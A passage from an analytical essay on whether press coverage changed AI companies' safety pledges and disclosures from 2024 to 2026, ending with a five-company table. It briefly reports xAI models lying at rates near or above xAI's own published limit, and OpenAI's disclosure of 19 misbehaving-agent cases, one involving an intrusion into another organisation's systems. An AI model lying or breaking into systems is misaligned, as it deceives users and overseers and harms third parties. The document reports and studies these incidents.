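xAI had made a more explicit pledge than most. Its first draft framework, in February 2025, consisted largely of placeholders, and it published a fuller version in August, six months after its own deadline, according to Gallagher. That version contained the 50 percent limit on lying that its coding model exceeded a week later. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent. Like Allergan's 9.5 percent price increases, this kept just within a published limit, and it doesn't show whether the limit changed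 how the company trained the model.

The Index faulted Google DeepMind's pause pledge, but the company had expanded its framework in September 2025 to cover harmful manipulation. Five months earlier, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks it tests for before release. Both companies faced similar scrutiny, so criticism alone is unlikely to explain why they made opposite changes.

### Reversals after coverage

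The clearest case of coverage changing a company's conduct concerned employment contracts. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Within days Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed. OpenAI told former employees it would not take their shares and released most of them from the agreements.

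OpenAI could fix this quickly and cheaply, and it had a strong reason to, because researchers it wanted to hire might one day face the same contract. Piper also had documents, which made the practice hard to deny. Anthropic now promises in its RSP not to impose agreements that could stop staff from publicly raising safety concerns. This protection helps reporters discover other problems later.

Critical coverage has been less effective when safety reports were late or missing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, which describes a model's tests and limits. It published a short one about three weeks later, after reporters and researchers had pointed out that it was missing, but some experts said it had too little detail to be useful. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report that April, it told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and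 so did not need one.

In October 2026, Anthropic agreed to revise a federal AI safety bill it had been circulating in Congress, after Politico published a confidential draft and the bill drew a backlash over safety. The draft would have let the government block a model only if it persuaded a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. It would also have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

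Safety advocates considered the draft worse than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill. They objected that evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expected auditors to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Four days after the leak, Stanciuc reported that Anthropic had told lawmakers it would rewrite the part about state laws because the wording was "not precise enough".

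Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, said the draft bill put ideas the company had advocated for months into legal language and left out some it would eventually like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026) replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthropic was addressing details while ignoring the main objection. He thought a company that started a negotiation by asking for so little would end up accepting even less.

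By late November Anthropic's public position had moved further. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The draft bill was a lobbying document and had never been a public promise, so the case is stronger evidence that criticism can change a company's position than of what happens to safety pledges. Anthropic changed its position only after somebody leaked the text.

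### New promises in November 2026

Amodei's essay of 30 November also gives some reason to doubt that criticism had taught Anthropic to promise less. The company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and he said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. He said no incident had prompted the delay. The Straits Times reported that the delay had helped staff find and fix more than 18,000 security issues.

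Anthropic also explicitly pledged to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Outside evaluators with access to the company could check whether it does so. But Amodei had recommended waiting 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times attributed the shorter wait to pressure from investors to keep releasing models. The shorter wait also fits Karnofsky's advice that companies promise only what they are confident they can do.

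In April, Mowshowitz had expected Anthropic never to pause if doing so would seriously hurt the company, and had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if it did so for an extended period. Amodei argued that six weeks is substantial when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Whether that counts as an extended pause is debatable. But nine months after dropping its promise to hold back, Anthropic did so anyway, so the weaker pledge did not lead directly to less caution.

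*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes the company's new measures as first steps that it hopes "to formalize over time". A company that announces a delay already under way gets credit for caution and runs little risk of a later story about a broken promise. CNN's headline about the paused releases shows how favourable the coverage can be. The company also keeps more freedom than it had under the old RSP, because nothing obliges it to delay the next model.

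Amodei believes that praise for one AI company can influence the others. He asks people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, favourable stories about a company that keeps a difficult promise could influence its rivals as much as hostile stories about one that doesn't. However, his evidence is his own recollection, and the theory reflects well on his company.

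On 9 September, Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Public attention to the risk surged, according to *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), and within days heads of leading AI companies called for slower development. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October, after more criticism, Amodei defended his record by pointing out that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months.

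Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that critics issued a statement the day before condemning the company's risk-taking, and that the statement now has more than 1,000 signatories. The organisation that led the statement also publishes Hiscott and Hendrycks's newsletter. Amodei's essay followed 12 days later, but Anthropic must have decided to delay the November training run before the statement came out, so the statement can't have caused the delay.

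Public ownership could strengthen or weaken Anthropic's promises. Shareholders may punish delays, and a listed company can be sued over misleading statements. Like Moderna, Anthropic now has a legal reason to describe its plans as forecasts and warn that they may change.

### Pledges and disclosure at five companies

| Company | Explicit pledges, before and after | Disclosure, before and after |
|---|---|---|
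| Anthropic | Promised to pause if safeguards fell behind. Now promises delays only under conditions that depend on rivals, plus a 14-day wait before new models help build later ones. | Published safety reports on its models. Now also publishes regular Risk Reports, and METR has reviewed part of one. |
| OpenAI | Barred development of models that stayed "critical" after safeguards. In 2025 it switched to judging whether safeguards were sufficient, and in 2026 it added required reviews. | Left changes out of its 2025 list. By October 2026 it had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, many of them months late. |
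| Google DeepMind | The Index says it weakened its pledge to pause. It added harmful manipulation to its framework in 2025. | Published its Gemini 2.5 Pro model card late. In 2026 it mentioned extra tests of Deep Think only when a watchdog asked again. |
| Meta | The Index says it weakened its pledge to pause. | Completed the Index's 2026 survey. |
| xAI | Had only a draft framework until August 2025, then set a numerical limit on lying and released a model that exceeded it. | Published its full framework six months late and did not answer the 2026 survey. |

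Four of the five companies weakened their pledges to pause. Anthropic and OpenAI clearly disclosed more about risks and incidents over the same period. The evidence on the other three is too thin to show a trend in disclosure.

Critical coverage is a poor explanation for the weaker pause pledges. OpenAI loosened its framework in April 2025, ten months before the harsh headlines about Anthropic, and Anthropic had begun discussing its own change by then. Competition is a more likely cause, because it affected all four companies and Anthropic cited it openly. Politics probably mattered too. In 2023, Karnofsky hoped voluntary policies would lead to regulation of every developer, but by 2026 he saw little political will for rules that would keep the risks low.

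The growth in disclosure also has several possible causes. California began requiring large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks in January 2026, the month before Anthropic introduced Risk Reports. OpenAI had serious incidents to explain, and an intrusion into another organisation's systems is hard to keep secret. OpenAI's reversal on its exit agreements has the fewest alternative explanations to press coverage, because it came within days of the first article.
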